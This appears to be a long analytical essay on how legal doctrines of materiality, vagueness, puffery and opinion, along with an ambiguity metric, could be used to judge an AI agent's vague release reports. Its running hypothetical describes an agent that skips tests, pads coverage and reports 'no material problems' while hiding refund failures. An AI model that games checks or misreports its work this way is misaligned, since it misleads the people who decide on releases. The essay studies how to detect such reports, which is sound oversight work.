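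The staff's list of circumstances includes hiding a missed forecast, turning a loss into a profit, masking a change in a trend, concealing a breach of a loan agreement, raising managers' bonuses and covering up an unlawful transaction. The staff described the list as incomplete. They also reasoned that managers who deliberately misstate profits by a little under 5 percent, to stay below the threshold, presumably believe that the amount matters to investors, and that this is evidence that it does. An adjudicator could reason the same way about an agent that pads its test suite with trivial tests to reach 90 percent.

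In 2011 the drug company Matrixx asked the US Supreme Court to adopt a threshold that scientists already use. It had not told investors about reports of adverse reactions in some users of its cold remedy, Zicam. It argued that such reports could be material only if they were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so many. The Court unanimously rejected this argument (Seyfarth, 2011). According to Pillsbury's *High Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Materiality Test*, the Court reasoned that doctors and the US drug regulator often act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance, so a reasonable investor may too. Investors who sue still need "something more" than the existence of some reports. There was much more in this case, including a press release suggesting that studies had cleared Zicam of causing loss of smell when Matrixx had done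 no such studies, according to the Court's account quoted in Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright Line Test for Materiality*.

The stage of a negotiation, the size of an error and the strength of a statistical result are all useful to know, but the Court and the SEC's staff declined to make any of them decisive because none reliably indicates what the reader of a company's statement needs to know.

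This openness also gives people room to excuse their own errors. In *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, Acito, Burks and Johnson examined correspondence in which SEC staff questioned companies about errors in their accounts. In most of the cases they reviewed, managers argued that an error was immaterial even though it exceeded 5 percent of earnings, often by a wide margin and in several periods. The managers were generally open about this, and some may have been right. But the SEC's staff had insisted on judgment so that small errors would not escape scrutiny, and managers used the same freedom to excuse large ones. That is a reason to have somebody other than the speaker apply the standard.

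### Reasoning by example

None of these decisions defined "material" well enough for anyone to deduce the next result. Edward Levi argued in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949) that case law works by comparing cases rather than by deduction. A judge notices that a new case resembles an old one, states the rule the old case seems to contain, and applies it to the new one. Since each judge restates the rule, it can change with use.

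Levi's main example is the word "dangerous", which is closely related to the agent's "safe". Nineteenth-century courts usually let people sue a manufacturer only if they had bought from it directly, but made an exception for dangerous things. New York's judges counted a mislabeled poison as dangerous in 1852. They later refused to count a steam boiler that had exploded, but they did count a badly built scaffold and a large coffee urn. By 1916, when the state's highest court considered a car with a defective wheel, Judge Benjamin Cardozo could write that a thing is dangerous if it is reasonably certain to put people in peril when made carelessly. The exception had grown until little was left of the original rule, though no judge had planned this.

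Judges can reason like this without sharing a theory. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people accept a result and a modest reason for it while disagreeing about the underlying principles. For instance, they may agree that an online service should treat children differently from adults without agreeing why. At the payment company, an engineer might object to the failed refunds because they reveal a defect, a lawyer because the company owes the money, and a support manager because customers will complain. All three can sign a ruling that the failures matter because they keep customers from getting their money back, though they would probably never agree on the ultimate purpose of release reviews.

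The weak point of reasoning by analogy is that any two cases are alike and different in endless ways, so a judge needs some view about which likenesses count. Sunstein concedes this, and in later work he accepts that analogy needs some theory behind it. But he argues that broad principles restrain judges even less. His example is *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld forced sterilization by appealing to the public welfare. Sunstein thinks this principle would have had much less force if Holmes had tested it against narrower ones that also explained the earlier cases.

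Ronald Dworkin, the other legal philosopher Caputo relies on, held that a judge has to ask what values past decisions serve. Courtesy is his example. Someone who had only a list of courteous acts could go badly wrong where courtesy requires the opposite. The same could happen with "thoroughly". A sample of a few dozen tests may have been thorough when a person had to run each one by hand, but it looks careless when an agent can run all 400 in minutes. A body that copied its old rulings without asking what they were for would miss this change. Caputo concludes, sensibly in my view, that examples and principles need each other.

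### A court and a library of cases

Abiri (2024) makes the most ambitious proposal for AI, a new court, in *Public Constitutional AI*. The paper starts from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a list of written principles, and argues that the public should write the list. Citizens would first learn about the issues and send in suggestions. A smaller group of experts, policymakers and representatives would then draft the text in private, and the public would approve it by a vote or some other means. Developers of powerful models would have to train them on the approved text.

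An AI Court would interpret this constitution. A plaintiff could file a case claiming that an AI system had violated one of the constitution's principles, and Abiri expects companies, civil society groups, social movements and ordinary citizens to bring most cases. The court would choose cases to review, examine the facts, apply the principles and its own earlier rulings, and decide whether a violation had occurred. Each ruling would go into a public repository. Suppose the court found that a lending system had violated a principle of fairness by rejecting qualified applicants from minority neighborhoods more often than white applicants with similar finances. Developers would add this case to their training data so that later models would learn to avoid the pattern. A model could also cite the precedents behind its decision, and people could then argue that a cited case was different or wrongly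 decided.

Developers cannot retrain a model every time a court rules, so Abiri thinks the case law would mostly help in training and evaluating new models. A customer who disputed the report on the payment service might improve the next generation of agents without getting an answer about this release. Abiri calls the scheme a thought experiment and leaves the question of remedies largely open.

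Researchers at the University of Washington have worked on a collection of cases without a body to adjudicate them. As Caputo describes their method, they first collected "seed" cases from existing case studies and from a forum where people ask for legal advice. One seed concerned a request for a legal strategy for a mobile game company. The researchers wrote five kinds of response that an AI system might give, ranging from a warning that the request broke its content policy to a specific answer with facts. Legal experts then said which they preferred and what would change their minds, such as learning that many of the game's players were children. The team extracted "key dimensions" from these discussions, including the user's location, the presence of vulnerable people and the nature of the legal matter.

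A language model then rewrote each seed along those dimensions, for example by changing only a person's age. Members of the public judged whether each variant belonged in the collection and how good the AI system's possible responses to it were. If their answers change when a person in the case turns eighteen, the pair of cases shows that age matters and roughly where the line falls. The team's next step was to use the finished collection to guide a model, but nobody had done this when Caputo, who has since begun working with the team, wrote most of his essay in 2024.

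The method would suit the payment service well. The four failed refunds could be the seed, and the dimensions might be what the failing function does, how many customers use it and how easily the company can repair the harm. With three values per dimension, there are 27 variants, which a panel could judge in an afternoon, but adding two more dimensions raises the number to 243. Caputo points out that teaching a model a distinction may take many examples, so reasoning by example would save less work than expected.

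Caputo's more basic complaint about the experts is that whoever picks the dimensions has already decided which similarities count, and people outside the group have no say. He would let members of the public choose principles, have a model generate cases that test them, and ask people who started from different principles to judge the same case. When they reach the same answer, it is added to the collection as an incompletely theorized agreement. The proposal is attractive but untested, and Caputo calls for experiments. It may also suit questions of fairness better than questions about software. Few members of the public could judge whether forty missing tests matter, and a company that ignored its engineers on this would get worse rulings.

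### Rules and judgment in developers' own documents

Caputo argues more broadly that training a model and guiding a judge are the same kind of problem. A model extends patterns in its training data much as a judge extends precedent, and both need direction when past examples support more than one answer. He compares Constitutional AI to Dworkin's theory because it relies on values, and he compares the case collections to Sunstein's theory. He suggests combining the two approaches, so that ranked principles settle conflicts and decided cases give the principles specific meaning.

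*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys this kind of work and divides it into three approaches: making AI systems comply with the content of existing law, borrowing legal methods of interpretation, and using legal institutions as models for new safeguards. Precedent belongs mainly to the second. Kolt and colleagues observe that developers give their systems little help with vague principles. For instance, OpenAI's specification for its models illustrates "uphold fairness" with only a few short scenarios, whereas a court would have a long series of decided disputes. They also value the legal practice of giving reasons, because it lets people who cannot watch every decision check the explanation afterwards.

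Developers have also chosen between rules and judgment. Caputo recounts an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers trained a model on little more than the instruction to do what is good for humanity. The model detected harmful responses better than one trained on human ratings, but more specific principles gave the researchers finer control over particular behaviors. The researchers also admitted that the instruction left the model to work out what "good for humanity" means.

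In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says it generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but thinks they fail in unforeseen situations. It keeps absolute prohibitions for a few extreme cases, such as helping to create weapons that could kill large numbers of people. According to Kolt and colleagues, the original constitution gave little guidance on resolving conflicts between values, and in the new version Anthropic tries to explain how to resolve them. Anthropic's approach supports open standards only in part, because the judgment it wants to cultivate is the model's own, whereas an adjudicating body would review that judgment from outside.

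### Conduct and truth

Most of these proposals deal with what AI systems do. Abiri's court would decide whether a system violated a principle, the Washington team asked how a system should respond to a request, and Caputo writes about how models should make decisions. None of them set out to decide whether a sentence such as "I found no material problems" is true.

Some of these proposals could be extended to judge whether an AI system's statements are true. If a public constitution contained a principle of honesty, a plaintiff could bring a misleading report before Abiri's court. The case collections would only need their panels to judge whether a statement is true of the facts instead of whether a response is appropriate. Kolt and colleagues come closest, because one of their examples of lawful behavior is an AI system that makes no fraudulent claims when it markets a product. A body that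 enforced this would have to examine statements. But fraud usually requires some form of knowledge or intent, whereas a company deciding whether to release software wants to know whether an agent's report is true, whatever the agent knew.

### The payment service before a panel

Suppose the company refers the dispute over its agent's report to a panel made up of an engineer, a payments specialist and a customer support manager.

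The panel would begin with the report's reader, the person deciding on the release. A test modeled on *TSC* would count a problem as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable person in that position would consider it important to the decision. Under *TSC*, a fact can be material without changing the outcome, so the test can apply even though sensible engineers disagree about whether to ship with the four refund failures. For example, an engineer who would ship now and repair the refunds next week still needs to know that they are broken.

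The panel would start with the failure rate of 1.1 percent, which looks like a minor problem. It would then look at where the failures fall. If six of the 360 tests cover refunds in the affected currency, four of those six, or 67 percent, failed. Four failures scattered at random over 360 tests would all land on those six about once in 46 million tries, so the failures very likely have a common cause. Customers who ask for a refund in that currency will often not get it.

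At 40 refunds a month averaging $90, the company would fail to return at most $3,600 a month, which is a small sum. A panel that weighed probability against magnitude, as in *Basic*, might hesitate over that sum if the harm were unlikely, but here the harm is close to certain and the company owes the money. I think the panel would rule that the problem is material and that the agent's claim to have found no material problems is false. It could rule narrowly that a repeatable failure to return customers' money is material, even when few customers use the function, unless the report discloses it. The last condition follows *TSC*, where the Court judged each omission against everything else in the document. If the agent had listed the four failures beside its conclusion, the reader could have weighed them.

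Whether "thoroughly" is accurate depends on facts that nobody has yet supplied. The panel would ask what the forty missing tests cover and why the agent skipped them. The claim can stand if they check the color of buttons, but it is false if they check card payments, even though the agent reached the 90 percent that a rule might have required. If the log doesn't contain this information, the panel could follow *TSC* on another point, where the Court thought it fair to resolve doubts against managers because they control the document's contents. The agent likewise chose the word and could have listed the missing tests, so the panel would rule against it unless it supplied the list.

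The panel would decide in later cases how far the ruling extends. In one, four tests fail because the emails confirming refunds contain a spelling mistake. The panel could distinguish the precedent, since customers still get their money. In another, every refund arrives but each payment takes nine seconds. The precedent doesn't cover this either, but a delay that affects every customer could be material for other reasons, which the panel would have to explain.

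A rule that treats any failed refund test as material would have produced the same verdict on the four failures with much less effort. The panel does better on the missing tests and the slow payments, because a rulemaker would have had to anticipate those problems.

### Guidance that comes too late

Someone who prefers rules will object that the agent wrote its report on Monday and didn't learn what "material" meant until Friday. The objection is right about the first case of its kind.

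A ruling issued on Friday can still guide the agent's claims the following Monday, because a developer can add it to the agent's instructions the same evening. An agent that makes 3,000 claims a day will make nearly all its claims after the panel's early decisions, so in principle the standard gains content before most of the conduct it governs. Experiments would have to test whether such rulings make later verdicts predictable.

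A case collection would reduce the delay further, because its panels can decide invented cases before any real dispute arises. If the company had asked about failed refunds in a rare currency when it set up the system, the agent could have consulted the answer on Monday. The company can also publish a provisional threshold, just as the SEC's staff allows 5 percent as a starting point. It might presume that a failure rate below 1 percent is immaterial and let the panel overrule the presumption for stated reasons. Agents would then know in advance which failure rates are likely to be judged immaterial.

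A speaker who is unsure how an open standard applies can also add facts, an option that most other conduct doesn't offer. A driver who is unsure what speed is reasonable still has to choose one, but an agent that is unsure whether four failures are material can report them in one more sentence. If it does this with every doubt, its reports will become the avalanche of trivial information that the Court feared in *TSC*, so it still needs some sense of what matters. But in the few close cases, it can include the facts without having to predict the ruling.

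The record of "material" in the courts is less reassuring. TSC's shareholders received the disputed document in November 1969, but the Supreme Court didn't announce its test until June 1976, and it then sent the case back for further proceedings. Basic first denied its merger talks in October 1977, and more than ten years later the Court sent that case back too. After the Zicam decision, an article in the National Law Review noted that, without a bright line, each manufacturer would have to decide for itself which adverse reports were material. In the subtitle of a law journal note, *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*, Brecher complains that the decision throws companies "off the scent" of a definition.

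A company's own panel could rule in days, and it could label a report false without punishing anyone, so its first rulings would be less unfair than a court's. The first agent judged on a question would still have no earlier ruling to follow. For example, if an agent's payments take nine seconds and the panel hasn't yet ruled on delays, the agent can either guess how the panel will rule or state the nine seconds in its report.

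## The case for refusing to judge what is too vague

An agent that states the nine seconds gives its reader a fact anyone can check, and no panel has to decide whether the delay was material. A company could require this by refusing to judge "no material problems" until the agent restates it in words that different readers apply in the same way. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, US courts similarly decline to enforce a law that is too unclear, and the legislature can then write a clearer one.

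### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

The doctrine comes from the constitutional guarantee that the government will not take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926) supplied the usual test. Oklahoma had made it a crime for state contractors to pay less than the "current rate" of daily wages in the "locality" of the work. But employers in one area paid different wages for the same job, and nobody had said how far a locality extended. The Supreme Court held the law void on the ground of fair notice, because people of common intelligence would have to guess at its meaning.

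The other ground is protection from arbitrary enforcement. In *Papachristou v. Jacksonville* (1972), the Court struck down a Florida city's vagrancy ordinance that covered "habitual loafers" and "common night walkers". Police had used it to arrest two white women and two Black men for "prowling by auto" on their way to a nightclub. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Court struck down a California law that required people who loitered or wandered to show "credible and reliable" identification when an officer asked. Each officer decided what counted as credible. Police had detained or arrested Edward Lawson, who brought the case, about fifteen times in under two years. The Court said the more important part of the doctrine is the requirement that laws include guidelines for enforcement.

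*Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972) is the best-known statement of both grounds, and adds that a vague law leaves basic policy decisions to police, judges and juries. Yet the Court upheld the ordinance, which banned noise that disturbed a school in session. The school setting made the wording clear enough, because a judge could ask whether the noise had disrupted lessons.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, says the bar for striking down a law for vagueness is high, and that criminal laws need to be more precise than civil ones because the consequences are more severe. Whether an AI agent is owed fair notice is a separate question, but a company that decides what "material" means only after seeing the failures is doing something similar to arbitrary enforcement.

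### Why "reasonable" usually survives and "annoying" did not

A Cincinnati ordinance made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a sidewalk and behave in a manner "annoying to persons passing by". The city convicted a student demonstrator and several picketers in a labor dispute. Ohio's highest court upheld the convictions. It reasoned that everyone understands "annoying" and offered synonyms such as "to vex" and "to irritate". It added that the test did not depend on each complainant's sensitivity, but didn't say whose sensitivity mattered.

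In *Coates v. Cincinnati* (1971), the US Supreme Court overturned convictions under a law against annoying conduct. It distinguished an "imprecise but comprehensible normative standard", which a legislature may use, from a law that specifies no standard at all. People are annoyed by different things, so guilt could depend entirely on whether a particular policeman was annoyed. The word "annoying" had survived in an earlier case about "offensive, derisive or annoying" speech because the state's courts had narrowed that law to words likely to make an average listener fight. The narrowed law specified whose reaction counted and what that reaction had to be.

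"Reasonable" usually comes with a reference point. A jury can ask what a careful person would have done in the defendant's circumstances, even if jurors disagree about the answer. But a law that uses the word can still be too vague. In 1921 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices. In 1963 it let the government prosecute a company for "unreasonably low prices" because the company had sold below cost, which gave the word a reference point.

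By this test, "material" looks like a usable standard, since it refers to a particular reader and decision. "The service is safe" is a weaker standard if the agent doesn't say who might be harmed or how much risk is acceptable. Two engineers could then disagree because they were answering different questions.

### Eighty-five miles per hour

In 1996 Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars. Drivers had to keep to a speed "no greater than is reasonable and proper", given the traffic, their brakes, the vehicle's weight, the view ahead and the road's slope, width and surface. At about eight on a Sunday morning that March, Rudy Stanko passed a highway patrol officer, who followed him for eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour and then ticketed him.

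In Stanko's favor, his Chevrolet Camaro was a nearly new sports car, the road was dry, and there was hardly any traffic. But the road was also narrow, with hills, curves, no shoulders and occasional bumps from frost. Two juries convicted him. He appealed, arguing that the law was too vague, and the case reached the state's highest court as *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko*.

The officer considered 85 mph unreasonable but never said what speed would have been reasonable. Montana's attorney general couldn't name one either. One of the judges asked him how fast someone could drive a new car on a clear, dry interstate with light traffic and be sure of obeying the law. He answered that it depended on the place, the officer's discretion and the driver's own judgment. About 190 officers patrolled the roads without specific guidelines on when a speed became illegal.

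In December 1998 the court ruled for Stanko by four votes to three. The majority reasoned that the law listed factors but gave no way to weigh them, so a driver could not know when he was breaking it and each officer could set his own limit. To work out a reasonable speed on that road, someone would have had to calculate sight and stopping distances, which highway engineers normally do before they put up a sign. One dissenter pointed out that drivers had apparently understood the law for 43 years. Another thought that driving at 85 over blind hills, where a farm vehicle might appear, was plainly unreasonable, so Stanko could not object that the law was unclear in doubtful cases.

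The next day the same court decided another appeal by the same driver. Officers had clocked Stanko at 117 and 121 miles per hour as he came over the crests of hills, and a jury had convicted him on both counts of driving with "willful or wanton disregard" for safety. That phrase has no number in it either, and one officer would have charged a driver with recklessness above 110, the other at close to 120. The court still upheld the convictions in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998). Stanko had challenged the law only as it applied to his driving at 117, and he could reasonably have understood that this was forbidden.

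A facial challenge attacks a law in all its uses, while an as-applied challenge attacks its use against one person's conduct. The distinction matters for claims by AI systems because a phrase whose truth readers dispute in most situations may still be plainly false in one.

*Montana's speed law too vague, court says* (Deseret News, 1998) reports that after the first ruling, the attorney general said he would ask legislators for a limit of 75 mph on interstate highways. Legislators adopted it the following year. The ruling was probably not the only reason, because support for fixed limits had already grown after 265 people died on the state's roads in 1997, as Deseret News' *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn* reports. The state also kept the standard alongside the new limits, and the *Montana Code Annotated 2003* sets numerical maximums but requires drivers to go more slowly when conditions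 make a lower speed "reasonable and prudent".

### A clause that four decisions could not settle

Like Montana's court, the US Supreme Court has refused to enforce a law because nobody could say which cases it covered, but it did so only after trying for years to work that out itself. Under the federal Armed Career Criminal Act, a felon caught with a gun faces at least 15 years in prison if he has three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offenses. The Act counted burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives as violent felonies, along with any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". Lawyers call this last phrase the residual clause.

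The Court decided four cases about the clause in five years and used a different test each time.

| Year | Crime | Covered? | How the Court decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Attempted burglary | Yes | Compared its risk with that of completed burglary |
| 2008 | Drunk driving | No | Asked whether the crime was "purposeful, violent, and aggressive" |
| 2009 | Failing to report to prison | No | Relied mainly on a statistical report |
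| 2011 | Fleeing police in a vehicle | Yes | Relied on common sense, confirmed by statistics |

None of these tests helped much with the next crime. Attempted burglary clearly resembles a crime on the Act's list, but drunk driving doesn't, and most crimes have no statistical report.

The fifth case concerned Samuel Johnson, who had a conviction for possessing a short-barreled shotgun. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck the clause down and called its effort to interpret the clause "a failed enterprise". Scalia wrote the opinion. He had dissented in two of the earlier cases because he thought the clause too vague.

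Scalia found two uncertainties that were worse in combination. First, judges had to estimate the risk of an imagined "ordinary case" of the defendant's earlier crime, rather than look at what he had done. In the attempted burglary case, the majority had imagined a confrontation between an armed burglar and a homeowner or guard, while Scalia had imagined someone shouting "Who's there?" from a window and the burglar running away. Second, judges had to decide how much risk was "serious", using a list of very different crimes as a guide. Lower courts disagreed even about which facts to consider, and Scalia thought this more telling than disagreement about results.

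The government replied that some crimes are obviously risky. The Court answered that a law can be too vague even if it clearly covers some cases. It had struck down the grocery law even though a price of a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would surely be unreasonable. The Court also overruled its earlier refusals to call the clause vague, because following precedent is supposed to make law predictable and following these precedents had not.

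Alito (2015), dissenting in *Johnson v. United States*, complained that the Court was tired of the ACCA's residual clause and had twice rejected the same argument within eight years. SCOTUSblog's *The Court strikes down the ACCA's residual clause as vague* (2015) raises the possibility that the real problem was the ordinary-case method. That suspicion has considerable merit, since the majority itself wrote that it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a phrase like "substantial risk" to real conduct.

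In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the US Supreme Court extended the ruling to a similar clause that the government had used to order a man with two burglary convictions deported. Deportation is a civil matter, but four of the five justices in the majority applied the strict test for criminal laws because the penalty is so severe. In *United States v. Davis* (2019), the Court struck down another ordinary-case clause, in a law about using guns during violent crimes.

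These decisions give less support to refusing to judge the payment report than they might seem to. The report describes a test run with a log, so a reviewer can apply "material" to real facts, and the same Court has used that word for decades. "The service is safe in normal use" is closer to the residual clause, because a reviewer has to imagine normal use and then decide how much danger is too much.

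An older legal practice may be a better model. As Thomas (2015) recounts in his separate opinion in *Johnson v. United States*, courts before the late nineteenth century refused to apply vague laws in particular cases rather than striking them down. One English law imposed death for stealing "sheep, or other cattle", but judges applied it only to sheep because the other words were too loose. In 1815 an American judge wouldn't recommend that a jury convict sailors of making a "revolt" on a ship, since definitions of the word varied so widely. Eleven years later, he wrote a Supreme Court opinion that defined the offense. A company could likewise turn down one report without permanently banning its wording.

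### Vague praise, provable falsehoods and opinions

Those cases are about commands, but an agent's report is a statement. American law has separate doctrines for statements too vague to be true or false.

Puffery is the exaggerated or general praise that sellers give their goods. A buyer usually can't sue over it, because courts reason that no reasonable person relies on it. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery when it stood alone. It became a misleading claim of fact once Papa John's ran it with advertisements comparing the two chains' sauce and dough, although Pizza Hut still lost because it hadn't shown that the claim influenced buyers. An AI agent's statement that it tested something "thoroughly" could work the same way. The word sounds like self-praise when it stands alone, but its meaning is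 more definite next to a list of tests.

*Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990) dealt with defamation, which means damaging somebody's reputation with a false statement. A newspaper column suggested that a high school wrestling coach had lied under oath at a hearing about a brawl at a match. The newspaper argued that this was opinion, but the Supreme Court refused to exempt everything a writer calls opinion, because "In my opinion Jones is a liar" can do as much damage as "Jones is a liar". It relied instead on the requirement that a statement on a matter of public concern be provable as false, at least when the defendant is a news organization. The accusation of perjury met this requirement, since a court could compare the coach's testimony with other evidence. "I ran all 400 tests" would also meet it, but "The service is excellent" would not.

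The third doctrine fits the payment report best. Omnicare, a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were legal. The US government later sued, alleging that payments under such contracts were illegal kickbacks. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong, but that it can still mislead if the speaker omits important facts about its basis. An investor who reads "We believe our conduct is lawful" will assume the company made a proper inquiry. If the company never asked a lawyer, or ignored its lawyers' advice, the statement misleads even if the company believed it. The speaker does not have to mention every fact against the opinion, since readers know opinions often rest on mixed evidence.

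Even if "no material problems" is only the agent's opinion, a reader would assume that the agent knew of no repeated failure to refund customers, or would have mentioned one. By this reasoning the report misleads, and nobody has to decide exactly what counts as "material". *Omnicare* therefore lets the company fault some vague reports without defining their words or refusing to judge them.

### Measuring how far readers disagree

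Courts have never set a number for how vague is too vague. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure, called DELTA, for comparing the ambiguity of texts that tell people what to do, such as laws, contracts and policies. The paper uses "ambiguity" broadly enough to include vagueness. Earlier work by He and colleagues measured disagreement among models about principles for AI, and DELTA applies a similar idea to people.

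Each rater reads a policy and a concrete case, and then answers whether the policy permits the case and whether it prohibits it. With *q* = 1 for a yes to the first question and *q*′ = 1 for a yes to the second, the rater's judgment is

*x* = (*q* + 1 − *q*′) / 2

This is 1 if the policy permits the case and 0 if it prohibits it. It is 0.5 if the rater answers no to both questions, as might happen when a ban on using AI for homework meets a student who uses AI to quiz herself. If *x̄* is the average judgment of all the raters, the disagreement on that case is

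*d* = 4*x̄*(1 − *x̄*)

For each case, *d* runs from 0, when everyone gives the same clear answer, to 1, when the average falls exactly in the middle. A policy's DELTA score is the average of *d* over all the cases. It rises both when raters contradict each other and when individual raters can't tell what the policy implies.

For their main test, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university policies on speech. Some were fairly precise, such as a ban on true threats against a specific person, and others were platitudes, such as "The university affirms its commitment to truth." Thirty US adults, split equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents, applied each policy to 20 real campus controversies. The researchers then repeated the exercise with language models playing 30 invented stakeholders.

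The two rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relationship. That is a moderate result from only 20 policies on one topic, but it was much better than the alternatives. A score based on how concrete the individual words were had almost no relationship to the human ranking, and asking a model to rate each policy's ambiguity did only a little better.

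A further test shows why such direct ratings can fail. Dong and colleagues wrote ten policies that sounded vague but on which simulated raters should agree, and ten that sounded precise but contained a disputed concept. DELTA ranked the ten vague-sounding policies as the least ambiguous, while a model's direct ratings produced nearly the reverse order. The researchers designed the policies to expose this weakness in direct ratings, so the result doesn't show how common it is. But it is a good reason to test wording on cases rather than reject it because it sounds vague.

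There is some evidence that scores of this general kind can predict real disputes. Dong and colleagues cite work by Hall and Paschal on prediction markets, where people bet on future events under written contracts. Models scored the contracts for clarity using a checklist written for the purpose. In a pair of contracts where only one later led to a dispute, the disputed contract would have the lower clarity score about three times in four.

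Dong and colleagues looked for evidence that vague wording helps people agree, as its defenders sometimes claim. In four online public consultations, they found no reliable link between a statement's ambiguity and its support from opposing groups. In a separate set of group discussions, more ambiguous statements drew less strong agreement without winning over many opponents. These findings are correlations, and a release review is not a political debate, but they give the company little reason to think that asking for plainer reports would lose it much goodwill.

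### Rejecting a report and asking for another

DELTA applies to policies, but the company could adapt it by showing readers a log and asking whether the agent's claim is true of that log and whether it is false. The company would choose the logs and readers before the agent starts work, and reject any phrase that scores above a set threshold. Canada's Clarity Act, which followed a disputed referendum question about Quebec's independence, is a political precedent for checking words in advance. It lets the House of Commons judge whether a proposed referendum question is clear enough before anyone votes.

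Suppose ten readers check "I found no material problems" against five logs, and the company rejects phrases that score above 0.2. The readers' answers are invented.

| What the log shows | True | False | Neither | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every test passed | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One log message has a spelling mistake | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Four refund tests failed in one little-used currency | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.91 |
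| Every payment takes nine seconds | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary card payments fail | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The average is 0.45, so the company rejects the phrase. "I tested the service thoroughly" would probably fail too once the logs included different kinds of missing tests. The agent tries again: "I ran 360 of the 400 tests, and 356 passed. All four failures involved refunds in one currency. I have attached a list of the 40 tests I did not run." A verifier can check all of this against the log.

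The restatement needs checking too, because a new phrase may be no clearer than the old one. This problem came up in *United States v. Hemani* (2026), a case about a federal law that bars any "unlawful user" of drugs from having a gun. NPR's *Supreme Court sides with marijuana user who was barred from owning guns* (2026) reports the argument that "habitual user" is no less vague. The Court ruled for the marijuana user, but it based its ruling on the right to bear arms, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides United States v. Hemani* (2026).

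The threshold is the weakest part of the procedure. Dong and colleagues warn that their scores are relative and can only be compared between texts that the same raters tested on the same cases. In the table, removing the logs about refunds and slow payments cuts the average from 0.45 to 0.12, and the phrase passes. Whoever picks the logs can therefore decide the result. The company could reduce this problem by keeping the logs fixed and comparing each new phrase with others that it already trusts or distrusts. Even then, a threshold of 0.2 would mean nothing at another company.

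A phrase's average is also a poor guide to a particular report. If ordinary card payments had failed, all ten readers would have called "no material problems" false. Rejecting the report as too vague would then let the agent replace a plain falsehood with a better sentence. Byron White argued similarly in his *Coates* dissent that assaulting people or blocking their way is annoying by anyone's definition. The Court took the opposite view in *Johnson*, but it was deciding whether a law could send people to prison. A company can reject the phrase by default and still record a report as false when the log leaves no doubt.

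The company can also refuse to judge vague statements more often than a court can. When judges strike down a law, people may go without its protection until the legislature acts, whereas an agent with a log can rewrite its report in seconds. But the company loses the agent's help with the hard part, because the rewritten report doesn't settle whether the four refund failures should delay the release. The person responsible for the release has to decide. That may be an advantage if this person understands payments, but a manager who relied on the agent because he can't read test results is worse off.

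### Does refusal reward vague speakers?

If nobody judges vague reports, an agent can never be caught lying in one, which gives it an incentive to be vague. The law on puffery gives sellers the same incentive, since a pizza chain takes less legal risk by calling its sauce "better" than by claiming that it contains 30 percent more tomato. An agent trained to avoid false reports could likewise learn to describe all its work in vague words like "robust".

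The company should count a rejected claim as unsupported, as if the agent had reported nothing. If the company doesn't release software without a report, the agent then gains nothing by being vague. This puts the loss on the speaker, just as the loss falls on the government when a court holds void a vague criminal law it wrote, whereas the loss falls on the buyer when a court dismisses as puffery a slogan the buyer believed. The company should also keep the rejected wording from whoever approves the release, because a manager who has read "thoroughly tested" may go on believing it.

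This reply works for vague reassurances, which should not lead to a release, but not for vague warnings, which a company should investigate. Suppose the agent writes, "Something about the refund code looks unsafe." Readers would disagree about what that covers, but a company that ignored it as unsupported could lose its customers' money.

Refusal also does nothing about reports that are precise but selective. "356 tests passed" is true, and every reader would understand it the same way, yet it omits the four failures. The company can fix this by requiring every report to list all the tests that failed or did not run, which a verifier can enforce. But perhaps no test in the suite measures how long a payment takes. To fault an agent for leaving out the nine seconds, someone has to decide that the delay was "material", meaning important enough to mention.

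## The case that an AI model can apply the standard without a court

A model judge could decide in a few seconds whether a nine-second delay was important enough to mention. The company would give it the log, the report and a description of the report's reader, and ask whether that reader would have wanted to know about the delay. The company would not have to write thresholds beforehand, convene a panel or send the report back for plainer wording. People who favor this approach think that lawyers had to choose between rules and standards mainly because human judgment is slow and expensive, and that software can remove this constraint.

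### An instruction for every situation

Casey and Niblett (2017) made this argument about law in general in *The Death of Rules and Standards*. In their scheme, lawmakers state a goal, such as a balance between road deaths and travel time. Software that predicts the effects of behavior turns the goal into micro-directives, which are simple commands for each situation, and sends them to the people who have to act. A driver on a wet road at dusk might see a speed limit of 52 miles per hour on her dashboard for the next mile. She gets a number, as under a rule, but it reflects conditions that a judge applying a standard would consider only after the drive.

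Kaplow's list of outcomes for every possible case was only a thought experiment, but Casey and Niblett expect machines to produce its entries. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) points out that an algorithm can be far more complex than a traditional legal rule, so it can handle situations that a simple rule gets wrong. Under such a system, Rudy Stanko could have learned, before he drove at 85 mph, what speed Montana considered reasonable.

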